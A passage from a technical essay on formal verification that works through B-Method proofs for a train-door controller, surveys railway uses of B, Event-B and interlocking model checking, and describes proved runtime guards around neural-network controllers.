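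These replies are convincing where a loose model is both true and strong enough to prove something useful. Such a model is possible for braking distances because physics limits how fast a vehicle can slow down. Nobody has shown a comparable limit on how people respond to advice, and a model loose enough to include every response would probably rule out almost any answer the system could give.

Work from 2025 and 2026 fits this division. Tools have verified closed loops with known equations, a few state variables and short time limits, but two problems of this kind, docking and cart-pole, remain open. The learned certificates in cersyve have no time limit, but they cover systems with at most six state variables. For language, the proofs cover a classifier with 30 inputs, not a system that converses or acts.

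Tegmark and Omohundro's optimism about the effort verification requires has more support. Ladner and colleagues report that Vibecheck, a verifier built with an AI programming tool, took second place at VNN-COMP 2026. Better solvers may well settle the docking problem, whose equations everyone accepts. But they cannot check an assumption about whether the vehicle in front will reverse, which has to come from someone who knows the traffic.

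## How software is proved correct with the B-Method

With the B-Method, developers build software and its proof together, whereas a network verifier looks for a proof after the component is finished. Jean-Raymond Abrial created the method in the late 1980s, and it is best known for the control programs of driverless metros. *Applying a Formal Method in Industry* (Lecomte, Deharbe and colleagues, 2020) describes the main idea as avoiding errors during construction instead of testing for them later.

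Developers first write an abstract machine, a mathematical model of what the software must do. In each refinement step, they replace the current model with a more concrete one and prove that the new model respects the previous one. The last model, the implementation, uses only B0, a restricted part of the B language that a code generator can translate into C or Ada.

### A machine for train doors

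Suppose a train's doors may be open only when its speed is zero. An abstract machine that models this rule has variables with initial values, operations that change the variables, and an invariant that must always hold.

```
MACHINE Doors
SETS DOOR = {open, closed}
VARIABLES speed, door
INVARIANT
  speed : NATURAL & door : DOOR &
  (door = open => speed = 0)
INITIALISATION speed := 0 || door := closed
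OPERATIONS
  open_doors = PRE speed = 0 THEN door := open END;
  close_doors = BEGIN door := closed END
END
```

`:` means "is a member of", `&` means "and", `=>` means "implies", and `||` joins simultaneous assignments. `NATURAL` is the set of whole numbers from 0 upwards. The last line of the invariant is the safety requirement. `PRE` introduces a precondition, so other components may call `open_doors` only when the speed is zero.

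From this text, a tool generates proof obligations, statements that must be proved for the model to be correct. For an operation with precondition $P$ that makes the change $S$, the obligation is

$$I \wedge P \Rightarrow [S]\,I.$$

Here $I$ is the invariant and $[S]\,I$ is the condition under which $I$ is certain to hold after the change. For an assignment, we find this condition by putting the new value into $I$ in place of the variable. `open_doors` sets `door` to `open`, so we may assume

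$$speed \in \mathbb{N} \;\wedge\; door \in DOOR \;\wedge\; (door = open \Rightarrow speed = 0) \;\wedge\; speed = 0$$

and must prove

$$speed \in \mathbb{N} \;\wedge\; open \in DOOR \;\wedge\; (open = open \Rightarrow speed = 0).$$

The assumptions include $speed \in \mathbb{N}$, and $open \in DOOR$ follows from the definition of the set. The rest of the goal reduces to $speed = 0$, which is the precondition, so the obligation holds.

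Closing the doors preserves the invariant because $closed = open$ is false, and an implication with a false condition is true. The initial values satisfy the invariant for the same reason. By induction, the invariant therefore holds after any sequence of permitted calls.

### An operation that breaks the invariant

Now add an operation that increases the speed without any condition:

```
accelerate = BEGIN speed := speed + 1 END
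```

Its obligation includes the goal

$$door = open \Rightarrow speed + 1 = 0.$$

If the doors are open, the invariant gives $speed = 0$, and the goal then requires $1 = 0$. The obligation fails, and the counterexample is a stationary train that pulls away with its doors open. The repair is to require closed doors:

```
accelerate = PRE door = closed THEN speed := speed + 1 END
```

With $door = closed$ among the assumptions, the condition $door = open$ is false and the goal holds.

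A precondition does not put a test into the program. The code for `accelerate` only adds 1 to the speed, and the developers of any B component that calls it must prove that the doors are closed at each call. If handwritten code outside the B project calls the operation, there is no such proof, so the designer should instead write `IF door = closed THEN speed := speed + 1 END`, which leaves the speed unchanged when the doors are open.

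### Refining the door state to a Boolean

A refinement can store the door state as a Boolean variable, `is_open`. It needs a gluing invariant, which relates the new variable to the old one:

$$J: \quad is\_open = TRUE \Leftrightarrow door = open$$

The refined `open_doors` sets `is_open` to `TRUE`. To prove this correct, we assume that both invariants and the precondition hold, run the abstract and the concrete operation, and show that $J$ still holds. The goal is $TRUE = TRUE \Leftrightarrow open = open$, which is true. If the operation set `is_open` to `FALSE` instead, the left side would be false and the right side true, so the proof would fail.

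The general obligation also covers operations with several possible results. If $S$ is the abstract change and $T$ the concrete one, it is

$$I \wedge J \wedge P \Rightarrow [T]\,\neg[S]\,\neg J.$$

$[S]\,\neg J$ means that every result of $S$ violates the relation $J$, so $\neg[S]\,\neg J$ means that at least one result satisfies it. The whole formula requires every possible result of the concrete operation to match at least one possible result of the abstract operation. If an operation returns a value, the two models must also return the same value.

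The safety requirement does not need a second proof, because if `is_open` is `TRUE`, then $J$ implies $door = open$, and the original invariant then implies $speed = 0$.

Abstract operations often deliberately leave a choice to the implementation. *Teaching and Training in Formalisation with B* (Lecomte, 2023) describes an exercise about software that decides which sections of a railway line are occupied. The specification requires the software to mark every section where a detector reports a train, but allows it to mark extra sections as occupied, which delays trains.

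### From the last refinement to code

B0 excludes such choices, as well as abstract types like unlimited sets, so developers might replace a set with an array. According to Trélat's *Safely Encoding B Proof Obligations in SMT-LIB*, they then have to prove that the array is long enough for the largest set, that its operations preserve the set's properties, and that the relation between array and set continues to hold.

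The door machine has a similar limit. Its speed can be any whole number, but a 32-bit integer cannot exceed 2,147,483,647. The obligation that `speed + 1` fits into the integer type fails at that value, and no program can meet a specification that always allows another increment. The designer has to add a precondition such as `speed < 120` to the abstract machine.

Tools can do some of the refining. *A History of Formal Methods in Railways* (ter Beek, Fantechi and colleagues, 2026) describes BART, which applies rules to generate refinements and implementations from a specification. Its output still has to pass the same proofs.

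The proofs do not cover the step from written requirements to models or the step from models to generated code. *Applying the B Method*, a guide to the method's main tool, Atelier B, says that people have to check whether the models match the requirements, and that nobody has proved the code generator correct. One way to catch generator errors is to translate the same model with two different generators and compare the results while the system runs. The guide also warns that developers can generate code before every proof obligation has been proved, so anyone who receives code "developed with B" should ask whether all of them were.

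### Why no prover can settle every obligation

The language of B combines first-order logic, set theory and whole-number arithmetic with multiplication. That arithmetic alone is undecidable, so B can have no complete decision procedure like those for ReLU networks.

Automatic provers prove most obligations, and people guide the proofs of the rest. A person may tell the prover to consider two cases separately, to use a general fact for one particular value, or to replace a term with an equal one. Saved proof scripts often work for similar obligations. Guiding proofs takes skill, and CLEARSY, the company that maintains Atelier B, introduces proof in its first two courses but teaches it in depth only in the third, after months of practice with the language.

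Lecomte and colleagues give three reasons why an obligation may remain unproved:

- The obligation is true, but the prover did not find the proof.
- The prover's rules are too weak to prove it.
- The developer made a mistake in the model.

They advise ruling out mistakes before spending time on interactive proof. Reading the obligation is often enough, as it is for the unconditional `accelerate`.

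Some mistakes are in the invariant rather than the program. Suppose `accelerate` requires `ready = TRUE` instead of closed doors, and the other operations set `ready` to `TRUE` only when the doors are closed and back to `FALSE` before opening them. The train is safe, but the proof fails because the invariant allows a state with open doors and `ready = TRUE`. Adding `ready = TRUE => door = closed` to the invariant fixes this, but the developer then has to prove that every operation preserves the new condition.

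### Sending obligations to an SMT solver

Many individual obligations fall into decidable fragments even though the full language does not. The door obligations need only true-or-false variables, comparisons and addition, without quantifiers. An SMT solver can decide all such formulas. As with network properties, we give it the negation:

```
(declare-const speed Int)
(declare-const open Bool)
(assert (>= speed 0))
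(assert (=> open (= speed 0)))
(assert (not (=> open (= (+ speed 1) 0))))
(check-sat)
```

For this unconditional `accelerate`, the solver returns "satisfiable", with the doors open and the speed at 0. If we add `(assert (not open))` for the repaired precondition, it returns "unsatisfiable", which proves this part of the obligation.

Sets take an extra step. Déharbe, Fontaine and colleagues (2014), in *Integrating SMT solvers in Rodin*, use an example with a set of queued jobs and a set of active jobs that must not overlap. When job $j$ leaves the queue and becomes active, the obligation is

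$$active \cap queue = \emptyset \;\Rightarrow\; (active \cup \{j\}) \cap (queue \setminus \{j\}) = \emptyset.$$

A counterexample would need a job $x$ in both new sets. This job would have to be active or equal to $j$, and also queued and different from $j$. So $x$ would have been both active and queued before the change, which the assumption excludes. The assumption is a "for all" statement, but the solver only needs to apply it to $x$. Formulas of this shape are decidable because they mention finitely many objects and contain no functions that could produce new ones.

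Other obligations have quantifiers that the solver cannot remove as easily. It has to guess which values to try, and it may return "unknown". Even a "satisfiable" result can be a false alarm, because the translation may leave out facts about sets. Déharbe and colleagues had to add the fact that, for any given element, there is a set containing only that element. Without it, the solver found counterexamples that are impossible in set theory.

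The approach was tested on 2,456 proof obligations from academic and industrial models. The traditional provers left 196 unproved. Adding several SMT solvers, each with a one-second limit, reduced this to 31. No single SMT solver proved as many as the Atelier B provers, so the solvers worked best as an addition to them.

The translation also affects whether a solver reaches a definite answer. Trélat ran the solver cvc5 on 2,195 industrial obligations, each translated in two ways. The new translation represents sets and functions directly as functions, while the older one describes them through membership conditions. For 28 obligations, cvc5 gave a definite answer only with the new translation, and for 14 only with the old one. For 22 it returned "unknown" with both. A developer who gets "unknown" may therefore avoid a manual proof by trying a different translation.

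### Errors in the prover

Atelier B lets users add their own proof rules, and a wrong rule could prove a false statement. Lecomte and colleagues describe two safeguards. A separate prover checks the rules it can. For the others, the user writes a proof in ordinary language and a third party reviews it.

The tool's own rules and commands can also be wrong. *BARReL* (Bergeron and Trélat, 2026) presents a machine containing the claim that some integer is not an integer. Atelier B's interactive prover accepted a proof that proposed the smallest element of the empty set as that integer, even though no such element exists. The manual does warn that the command used in the proof does not check whether a proposed value is defined.

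They also found a faulty rule in the supplied database. According to this rule, if a set $a$ is neither a subset of $X$ nor equal to $y$, then $a$ has an element that is outside $X$ and different from $y$. This confuses $a$ itself with its elements. As a counterexample, let $a$ be the set whose only element is the empty set, let $X$ contain all non-empty sets of integers, and let $y$ be the empty set. The assumption is true, but the only element of $a$ equals $y$, so the conclusion is false.

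Bergeron and Trélat constructed both examples, and neither is evidence that a deployed program is wrong. Their remedy, BARReL, translates the obligations into Lean, a proof assistant whose small kernel checks every proof step. Users still have to trust that kernel, the translation and Atelier B's obligation generator. They also have to learn Lean and prove more obligations by hand, since Atelier B's automation left fewer unproved in Bergeron and Trélat's own case study.

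### Event-B and proofs about whole systems

The proof for the door machine is about a variable called `speed`, which equals the train's real speed only if the sensor works. A train standing on a slope can also start rolling without any call to `accelerate`. Ter Beek and colleagues cite this kind of gap as the reason for Event-B, which extends B from software to whole systems, including equipment and human operators.

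An Event-B model consists of events, each with a guard, a condition that must hold for the event to happen. We could add an event in which the train starts to roll. Its obligation fails when the doors are open, as it did for `accelerate`. Suppose we give the event the guard "the brake is released" and add the invariant "if the doors are open, the brake is applied". The obligation then holds, but the guard expresses the assumption that a train does not roll while its brake is applied, which engineers have to confirm by testing the brakes.

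According to CLEARSY, a system-level proof shows that the desired properties follow mathematically from a list of assumptions about the design, the equipment and its surroundings. Engineers can use this list to see exactly what else they need to check.

An event cannot happen when its guard is false, whereas an operation called outside its precondition may do anything. A refinement may therefore weaken a precondition, because the operation still works in every situation where it worked before. In Event-B, the guard of a refined event must be at least as strict as the original guard, so that the refined system does nothing the original could not.

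Event-B models of a whole system can become too large to manage. Lecomte and colleagues report that one model went through 190 iterations and needed the company's best experts. For signalling systems, they now write separate one- or two-page models that capture only the reasoning behind a safety property.

### Atelier B, Rodin and ProB

| Tool | Notation | Main use |
|---|---|---|
| Atelier B | B, and a slightly different form of Event-B | Writing models, generating and proving obligations, generating code |
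| Rodin | Event-B | Writing and proving system models, with plug-ins for further provers |
| ProB | Both | Running models step by step and searching their states for violations |

ProB complements the other two because it searches for concrete runs. On the machine with the unconditional `accelerate`, it would find that opening the doors and then accelerating causes the violation. Its search is exhaustive only if the model has finitely many states, so the speed would need an upper limit.

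Running a model can also reveal faults that no obligation covers. With the repaired `accelerate`, every obligation of the door machine holds, but no operation lowers the speed, so the doors can never open again once the train has moved. The invariant forbids open doors on a moving train but does not require that the doors can eventually open.

### Why B cannot prove a trained network

A developer could write the arithmetic of a small network in B0, at least if its weights are whole numbers, and prove that no sum overflows. But refinement also needs an abstract specification, such as the rule about the doors, which existed before the code. A network's weights are instead derived from examples during training, and nobody can write the abstract machine for a pedestrian detector.

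The original lookup table could serve as a specification for the ACAS Xu networks, but they only approximate it. The network that violated property 8 does not refine the table.

B can express a narrower specification, such as property 3 of ACAS Xu, but the steps between the specification and the network's weights are difficult. In ordinary software, each refinement records a design decision, and the gluing invariant defines what the new variables mean. Nobody knows what the values in a network's hidden layers mean, so there is no gluing invariant to write and no way to divide the proof into small obligations. This leaves one large obligation containing all 300 ReLUs, which a dedicated network verifier handles better.

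## What the B-Method and related methods have achieved in railways

RATP, the public company that runs the Paris metro, took up formal proof in the late 1980s, after tests had missed dangerous faults in its first computerised train-protection system. Such systems calculate how fast a train may go and brake it if it goes faster. *25 Years of Formal Methods at RATP* (Bonvoisin, 2016) reports that RATP began paying to turn Atelier B into an industrial product in 1993, and in 1995 required the supplier of a new driverless line to use B.

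Most published figures come from organisations with a stake in the method. Bonvoisin heads a division at RATP. CLEARSY sells support for Atelier B, and its research director, Thierry Lecomte, co-wrote the history with ter Beek and four others.

### SACEM, Line 14 and the Roissy shuttle

| | SACEM | Paris Line 14 | Roissy airport shuttle |
|---|---|---|---|
| In service | 1989 | 1998 | 2007 |
| Lines of B | None reported | 107,000–115,000 | 184,000 |
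| Lines of generated Ada | None | About 87,000 | 158,000 |
| Proof obligations | Not reported | 27,800–29,000 | 43,600 |
| Proved automatically | None | About 92% | 97% |
| Tests dropped | None | Unit tests | Unit tests |
| Faults found later | No unsafe behaviour in 26 years | No software change needed by 2016 | Not reported |

SACEM supervises train speeds on Line A of the RER, the Paris suburban network. After its developers had finished validating it by testing, trials on the track revealed unsafe behaviour. A group of software experts, including Abrial, then tried to prove the finished program correct by hand. According to Dmitrieva's *Formal methods for Safety Assessment of Critical Software at RATP* (2014), the proof revealed ten unsafe bugs that the tests had missed. Ter Beek and colleagues list SACEM as an early use of B, but Dmitrieva names Z, the older notation from which B grew.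 SACEM is therefore better seen as the project that led RATP to want B than as an early use of it.

For Line 14, Matra Transport International (later part of Siemens) wrote the safety-critical software in B from the start. Ter Beek and colleagues report over 115,000 lines of B and 27,800 proof obligations, about 2,250 (8.1%) of which people had to prove. *The B Method*, a set of course slides, lists 107,000 lines of B, 29,000 proofs and 87,000 lines of Ada. The small differences may come from counting different versions. Lecomte, in *Formal Methods for Safety Critical Systems*, gives 86,000 lines of B and 110,000 of Ada, probably because he swapped the two figures.

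The developers did no unit tests, which run each procedure separately, because they had proved that each procedure did what its specification required. They kept the integration tests and the tests of the whole system. Bonvoisin reports that the software never needed a modification in 18 years of service after the line opened. This is a strong result, but it doesn't show how many faults the remaining tests found before the opening.

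Developers of the shuttle at Roissy (Charles de Gaulle airport) reused the Line 14 process on a larger program. *Using B as a High Level Programming Language in an Industrial Project* (2021) reports that they wrote about a third of the B by hand and that Siemens's refinement tools generated the other 118,000 lines. Automatic refinement made the final code about 10% less efficient but greatly reduced the cost of development.

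One of the proved safety properties, similar to the training exercise described earlier, is that the set of occupied blocks must include every block (section of track) where a detector reports a train. The generated code represents this set as an array with one true-or-false entry per block.

The 97% includes 2,000 obligations proved with 61 reusable proof scripts. Without the scripts, the provers proved 92%, about the same as on Line 14. The developers also added 290 proof rules. A separate prover validated 243 of them and helped to validate another 27. People checked the remaining 20 by hand.

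Ter Beek and colleagues give almost the same totals for Roissy, with 183,000 lines of B and 43,610 proof obligations. CLEARSY's *Development of SIL4 safety software for the fixed automatisms* gives much larger totals. It lists 256,653 lines of B and 62,056 proofs for one of two trackside computers, and 65,722 lines and 12,811 proofs for the other. Its line counts include comments, but comments generate no proof obligations, so they can't explain the roughly 18,000 extra proofs for the first computer. CLEARSY may have counted a later version of the software.

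### Later lines

Siemens adapted its Line 14 development for the Canarsie Line in New York, the first full use in the United States of train control by continuous radio communication. The Canarsie Line was harder than Line 14 because trains with and without the new equipment shared the tracks. Alstom also used B for URBALIS 400, a radio-based control system that now runs on over 100 lines worldwide, according to ter Beek and colleagues.

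Paris converted Line 1 to driverless operation while the line stayed open. Siemens again wrote the software in B, and a second team among RATP's suppliers checked it. CLEARSY's *Analysis of the safety critical software of the PARIS CBTC line 1* describes how this team reread the models and the Ada code, examined the added proof rules and reran the proofs in Atelier B. Rerunning them would reveal a missing or outdated proof, but not an error in Atelier B itself.

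Lecomte claims that about 30% of the world's radio-controlled metros use Atelier B and that 25 years of use have led to no fatalities. Both figures come from the vendor, and his slides do not explain how he arrived at the 30%. That figure counts metros whose developers used the tool, so it does not measure how much of their software has been proved.

European procurement rules prevented RATP from requiring B of every bidder, so its tenders asked for B or another method that the bidder could show to be equally capable of proof. Ter Beek and colleagues describe formal methods as "mandatory" under the railway software standard EN 50128 in one passage and as strongly recommended in another. Bonvoisin explains that the standard highly recommends them but still allows a process based entirely on tests, which is why some suppliers never adopted B.

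RATP therefore began to formally verify software that other suppliers had already written. Its method, PERF, translates the source code into a formal model and searches for violations of the safety requirements. RATP applied it to train-control software on Lines 5 and 13. Bonvoisin says that every use of PERF so far had revealed unsafe bugs that the supplier's validation had missed, and that RATP fixed them before the systems went into service.

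### Proving that the specification is safe

All these proofs show only that software follows its specification. For the URBALIS 400 zone controller, the trackside computer that tracks trains and tells each one how far it may go, the B proof left open whether following the specification would keep trains apart. Engineers from Alstom, CLEARSY and the University of Düsseldorf later built Event-B models that link the trains' actual positions to the protective zones the software calculates. With these models they could prove that the specification keeps trains apart, and adjust the algorithm without making it unsafe.

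CLEARSY had done the same kind of work for New York's Flushing Line. The models covered collisions, excessive speed and trains passing over unlocked switches. To prove that none of these can happen, the engineers had to write down their assumptions about each subsystem, which they passed on to the people responsible for it. Lecomte says the modelling took two years and produced a 200-page report in ordinary language. CLEARSY could reuse much of the model for a second New York project with a different interlocking, which substantially reduced the effort of the safety analysis.

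In Paris, the need came from RATP's purchasing policy. Its train-control system, Octys, lets one supplier's equipment replace another's, so no supplier could vouch for the whole system. CLEARSY's engineers first wrote an informal argument for each safety property and then formalised it. Ter Beek and colleagues report that formalising the arguments often exposed gaps and unstated assumptions. Lecomte adds that later projects of this kind found several errors on networks already in operation, but he doesn't say what the errors were or how dangerous they were.

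### Checking the configuration data

Suppliers write train-control software once and adapt it to each line with data about the track. If the data contain a wrong speed limit or omit a switch, a correct program can still endanger a train. According to Lecomte, the data include 10,000 to 100,000 safety-related values, which may change daily during a project and must satisfy 1,000 to 2,000 rules.

A typical rule might be that the speed limit stored for a switch never exceeds the speed for which the switch was built:

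$$\forall s\,\big(s \in switches \Rightarrow limit(s) \le design(s)\big)$$

A tool can evaluate this rule by checking the switches one by one. The B language as a whole is undecidable, but this is not a problem here because each set in the data is finite. RATP's earlier checking programs hard-coded such rules and needed extensive redevelopment for each new line. Its later tool, OVADO, reads the rules as B formulas, so an engineer can change a rule without changing the program.

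Siemens needed data validation to complete its software proofs. Leuschel, Falampin and colleagues describe the San Juan metro in *Automated Property Verification for Large Scale B Models with ProB*. Siemens had proved the metro's software under certain assumptions about the track layout. Atelier B ran out of memory on about 80 of these assumptions, so Siemens used ProB, the tool that runs B models and searches for violations. In one early test, someone had deliberately put three errors into a dataset, and ProB found all three, along with a real error that manual review had missed.

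A TGV on the French high-speed network passed over a switch at La Milesse too fast because people checking the data had missed errors in it. The French accident investigators concluded that validation algorithms are essential for this amount of data and named formal methods as one way to validate it.

Ter Beek and colleagues describe data validation as B's most successful recent use and as standard practice in railway projects worldwide. In some projects, a second, independent tool repeats the check to guard against bugs in the first. Neither tool can detect an error that breaks no rule, such as an incorrect but plausible distance measurement.

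### The certificate for Atelier B

CLEARSY's *T2 certification for Atelier B* (January 2025) announced that the certification body CERTIFER had approved the tool for software at safety integrity level 4 (SIL 4), the highest in the railway standards. The certificate also covers using the tool to prove properties of whole systems. Ter Beek and colleagues date the certification to 2024, perhaps because the certified version is numbered 2024.6.

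T2 is the class for tools that check a design or program. An error in such a tool can let a fault go unnoticed but cannot introduce one. A code generator can introduce faults, and Lecomte noted in 2024 that the planned certificate would not cover code generation. A developer who relies on the certificate therefore needs a separate argument for the translation from B to C or Ada.

The certificate is also much weaker than a proof that the prover is correct. Certification examines the tool's stated purpose and how its makers verified and tested it. It doesn't rule out errors like the faulty rule that Bergeron and Trélat found in Atelier B's database.

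### Interlocking

Interlocking systems set switches and signals so that trains never receive conflicting routes. They are the closest industrial counterpart to the rule bases in the earlier sections, except that an interlocking stores which routes are in use. In each cycle, it calculates its next state from its current state and new requests.

Take two routes, A and B, that cross. Let $a$ and $b$ mean that the route is locked for a train, $q_A$ and $q_B$ that a train requests it, and $r_A$ and $r_B$ that a train has left and released it. A prime marks the next cycle:

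$$a' \leftrightarrow (a \wedge \neg r_A) \vee (q_A \wedge \neg b), \qquad b' \leftrightarrow (b \wedge \neg r_B) \vee (q_B \wedge \neg a)$$

The safety rule is that both routes are never locked together. In bounded model checking, a tool chains $n$ copies of these formulas and gives a SAT solver the question of whether the rule can fail within $n$ cycles. Here it can fail after one. If both routes are free and both requests arrive in the same cycle, each rule finds the other route unlocked, and both routes become locked. Giving A priority repairs this:

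$$b' \leftrightarrow (b \wedge \neg r_B) \vee (q_B \wedge \neg a \wedge \neg q_A)$$

Checking $n$ cycles does not guarantee that the next one is safe. To cover all cycles, the solver searches for a state that obeys the safety rule but is followed by one that breaks it. No such state exists with the repaired formula, because a locked route blocks the other and A gets priority when both are requested at once. Both routes start unlocked, so by induction they are never locked together.

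Induction can fail to prove that a safe system is safe, as in the example of one vehicle following another. Suppose each signal is green exactly when its route was locked in the previous cycle, and we want to prove that both signals are never green together. The solver returns an unreachable state in which both signals are red and both routes are locked, so both signals turn green in the next cycle.

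Commercial tools avoid this problem with $k$-induction, which assumes that the property has held for $k$ cycles in a row. With $k = 2$, the solver may assume that the signals were not both green in the second cycle, so the routes were not both locked in the first. The locking rules then prevent both routes from being locked in the second cycle, so the signals cannot both be green in the third. The solver must also check the first two cycles from a start state in which every route is unlocked and every signal is red.

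The first published attempts at verification, in the 1990s, handled only small stations or parts of them, because the number of states grows exponentially with the number of switches, signals and routes. Ter Beek and colleagues credit SAT solvers and induction with making larger stations feasible. A rule about one switch usually depends only on the equipment around it, so the tool can also leave out the rest of the station when checking that rule. Engineers can cut a large network into parts and verify each separately, provided they justify the cuts.

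Railway staff enter the track layout and a table of routes, with the conditions for setting each one. A program then generates the model and the safety rules, so staff don't have to write the formulas. Checking the model also checks the station's data, because a wrong entry in the table shows up as a counterexample.

In Paris, RATP first tried this in 2009 on Line 3bis, alongside ordinary tests, and then used it in production for Lines 1, 4, 8 and 12. CLEARSY's *Formal verification of RATP interlocking systems* describes earlier trials with data from Lines 3bis and 11. Alstom has verified interlockings on metro lines in Amsterdam, Lusail and Guadalajara with a tool called S3. Users of a rival tool from Prover Technology include the Stockholm metro, Britain's Network Rail and Canadian Pacific. Ter Beek and colleagues list the installations without giving numbers of routes or variables, so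 the list shows that the method works on real stations but not what its limits are.

Adoption can be slow even at RATP. In 2016, Bonvoisin expected a new family of relay interlockings to go into service with a full formal proof by 2019. Ter Beek and colleagues date the S3 verification of this family to 2024–2026.

### What it costs

In the Roissy shuttle project, work on the abstract model took 55% of the staff effort and work on the concrete model took 24%. Proof made up 29% of the abstract model work and 46% of the concrete model work, or about 27% of the whole project. Reading documents and asking questions about them took 18%. Nobody built the same software without B, so we can't tell from these shares how much effort the project would otherwise have taken.

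Siemens and RATP both report savings, based on their own estimates. Siemens concluded from Canarsie that the whole development, up to certification, cost less than conventional development would have. RATP found that replacing validation tests with proofs of finished software reduced the validation workload by roughly 25%. Bonvoisin adds that the first use of PERF on a product costs about as much as ordinary validation, and that the savings come when the software changes and engineers can rerun the proofs.

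Ter Beek and colleagues report that the use of B for software outside railways has declined, and they name the expertise it needs and the cost of proving every obligation as the main obstacles. B therefore probably saves money mainly where the alternative is already expensive. According to Lecomte, for instance, using B for SIL 4 software removes the need for two independent development teams.

### How much the record proves

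No study has compared similar railway projects with and without B. Craigen, Gerhart and Ralston (1993) included SACEM among the twelve case studies in *An International Survey of Industrial Applications of Formal Methods*. The three were outside experts, but they relied on interviews and publications and had the participants review their drafts. Most published cases are also successes, and a company that gave up on B mid-project had little reason to write about it.

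A lack of accidents is weak evidence that a system meets the SIL 4 target, which Lecomte gives as about one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. A hundred lines running day and night for 25 years would accumulate 22 million hours. Even counting 50 trains per line separately would give only 1.1 billion, well short of the three billion failure-free hours calculated earlier for such a rate. Conventionally developed metros also rarely kill passengers through software errors, so a clean record doesn't show whether B is safer than careful testing.

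The bugs that proof uncovered in tested software are better evidence. On SACEM and in the PERF projects, engineers tested a program and then tried to prove it safe, and each time the attempt revealed dangerous faults. A fresh team might have found some of them with a second round of tests.

Railways also suit these methods unusually well. A model can represent train positions as occupied and free blocks, and the operating rules change slowly. Most importantly, a train can stop, whereas an aircraft in flight has no equally simple safe state. When a detector fails, the software can treat the block as occupied, at the risk of a delay, so the proof needs only a cautious estimate of where the trains are.

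The software proofs assume that the processor carries out each instruction correctly, so the systems need separate protection against processor errors. At Roissy, the developers translated the B model into Ada twice and ran the result on a processor designed to detect its own errors. CLEARSY's safety computer runs four copies of each function, compiled in different ways, on two processors.

A proof also cannot cover a requirement that nobody wrote. People had been pushed onto the tracks of the Paris metro, and proving properties of braking curves would not have prevented this. RATP needed doors along the platform edge. Someone had to recognise the danger before CLEARSY developed a controller for such doors and later wrote software for them in B.

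None of the proved systems contained a learned component; engineers wrote the rules for blocks, routes and braking. The Roissy slides recommend the process they describe for procedural, logical software without floating-point numbers, which excludes most neural networks whether or not they can be specified.

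## Guarding a learned component with proved software, and arguing its safety

Because nobody can write a B specification for a pedestrian detector, engineers can instead write one for a small program, called a guard, that checks the network's output before it reaches the brakes. (Event-B also uses "guard" for the condition of an event.) When the network outputs an action, the guard passes it on if the guard can establish that the action is safe, and otherwise replaces it with a safe one. The guard can be small enough to prove correct with the methods that work for train software, however large the network is.

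The idea of guarding an untrusted component with trusted software is older than deep learning. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) traces it to the Simplex architecture, which engineers first used to try out new, complex controllers on safety-critical systems. Simplex has an untrusted high-performance controller, a safe controller, and a monitor that selects which one is active. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) treats such monitors as a practical complement to verification while complete verification of realistic learned systems remains infeasible.

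### A guard that brakes

Suppose a vehicle drives at $v$ metres per second towards a stationary obstacle $d$ metres ahead. Its brakes slow it by 1 m/s², about as fast as a metro train normally brakes, and take up to 1 second to act. The vehicle covers $v$ metres during the delay and $v^2/2$ metres while braking, so it can stop in time if

$$d \ge v + \frac{v^2}{2}.$$

At 20 m/s this is $20 + 200 = 220$ metres. The guard lets the network drive while the condition holds and brakes as soon as the condition fails.

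A computer can easily square a number, but $v^2$ takes the proof outside linear arithmetic. The designer can avoid this by replacing $v^2$ with a straight line that never lies below it. Between 10 and 20 m/s, the line $30v - 200$ works, because

$$(30v - 200) - v^2 = (v - 10)(20 - v),$$

and neither factor is negative in that range. The condition becomes $d \ge 16v - 100$.

| Speed (m/s) | Exact stopping distance (m) | Distance the guard requires (m) | Extra margin (m) |
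|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 60 | 60 | 0 |
| 12 | 84 | 92 | 8 |
| 15 | 127.5 | 140 | 12.5 |
| 18 | 180 | 188 | 8 |
| 20 | 220 | 220 | 0 |

When the vehicle is travelling at 15 m/s and an obstacle is 130 metres ahead, the guard brakes, although the vehicle could still have driven on for a moment. Braking early delays the vehicle slightly but does not make it less safe.

Outside the range, the line is dangerous. At 22 m/s the guard would require 252 metres, but the vehicle needs 264. At 5 m/s it would require $-20$ metres, which permits anything. For speeds below 10 m/s, the line $10v$ gives the condition $d \ge 6v$. The complete guard lets the network drive only if

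$$v \le 20 \;\wedge\; d \ge 6v \;\wedge\; d \ge 16v - 100.$$

A designer who finds 12.5 metres too wasteful can use more lines. With ranges 5 m/s wide, the extra margin never exceeds 3.2 metres.

The stopping distance also assumes that the vehicle doesn't speed up during the delay. If it is travelling at 15 m/s with exactly 140 metres left, and the network accelerates it by 1 m/s² until the brakes act, it covers 15.5 metres during the delay and 128 while braking, and hits the obstacle. The guard must either cut the power at once or use $v + 1$ in place of $v$, which raises the required distance to 156 metres. The one-second delay must also be counted from the last reading that passed the check, because if the guard checks twice a second, up to half of the delay may pass before it detects a violation.

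### When the proof covers the whole system

The proof shows that the vehicle stops in time if the guard's inputs are correct and the brakes work as assumed. To apply the proof to the real vehicle, engineers have to confirm several assumptions that the solver does not check.

The guard needs known limits on sensor error. If the distance reading may be up to 5 metres too long and the speed reading up to 0.5 m/s too low, the guard must add $5 + 16 \times 0.5 = 13$ metres to the distance it requires, and brake above a measured 19.5 m/s instead of 20. If a reading is missing, the guard must brake.

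A safe action must always be available. On a slippery surface, the brakes may manage only 0.8 m/s², and stopping from 20 m/s then takes 270 metres instead of 220. An aircraft cannot stop in flight, so its guard needs a backup manoeuvre and must reject any action after which that manoeuvre would no longer work. Collins Aerospace built such a guard around a collision-avoidance network from Boeing. *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Cofer, 2023) describes how a conventional planner computes a backup path while software predicts where the network's path and the backup path would lead, then selects one. The demonstration included a deliberately defective network.

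The network must also have no other route to the motor or the brakes. A maintenance interface or a shared data bus can provide one.

Repeated proposals can defeat a guard that estimates safety statistically. Suppose the guard wrongly accepts 5% of unsafe proposals, and the network sends a new proposal after each rejection. If all the proposals are unsafe and the guard's errors are independent, the chance that it accepts one is 40% after 10 attempts and 92% after 50. Wan, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation*, use this example to show why a low error rate for each proposal is not enough. They recommend that the guard first compute the set of all acceptable actions without using the proposals, then accept only proposals in that set, so that the number of attempts no longer matters.

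They prove that the probability of a safety violation is then at most the sum of two things:

- the probability, added up over all decisions, that the set contains an unsafe action
- the remaining risk that the design-time safety proof does not hold for the real system

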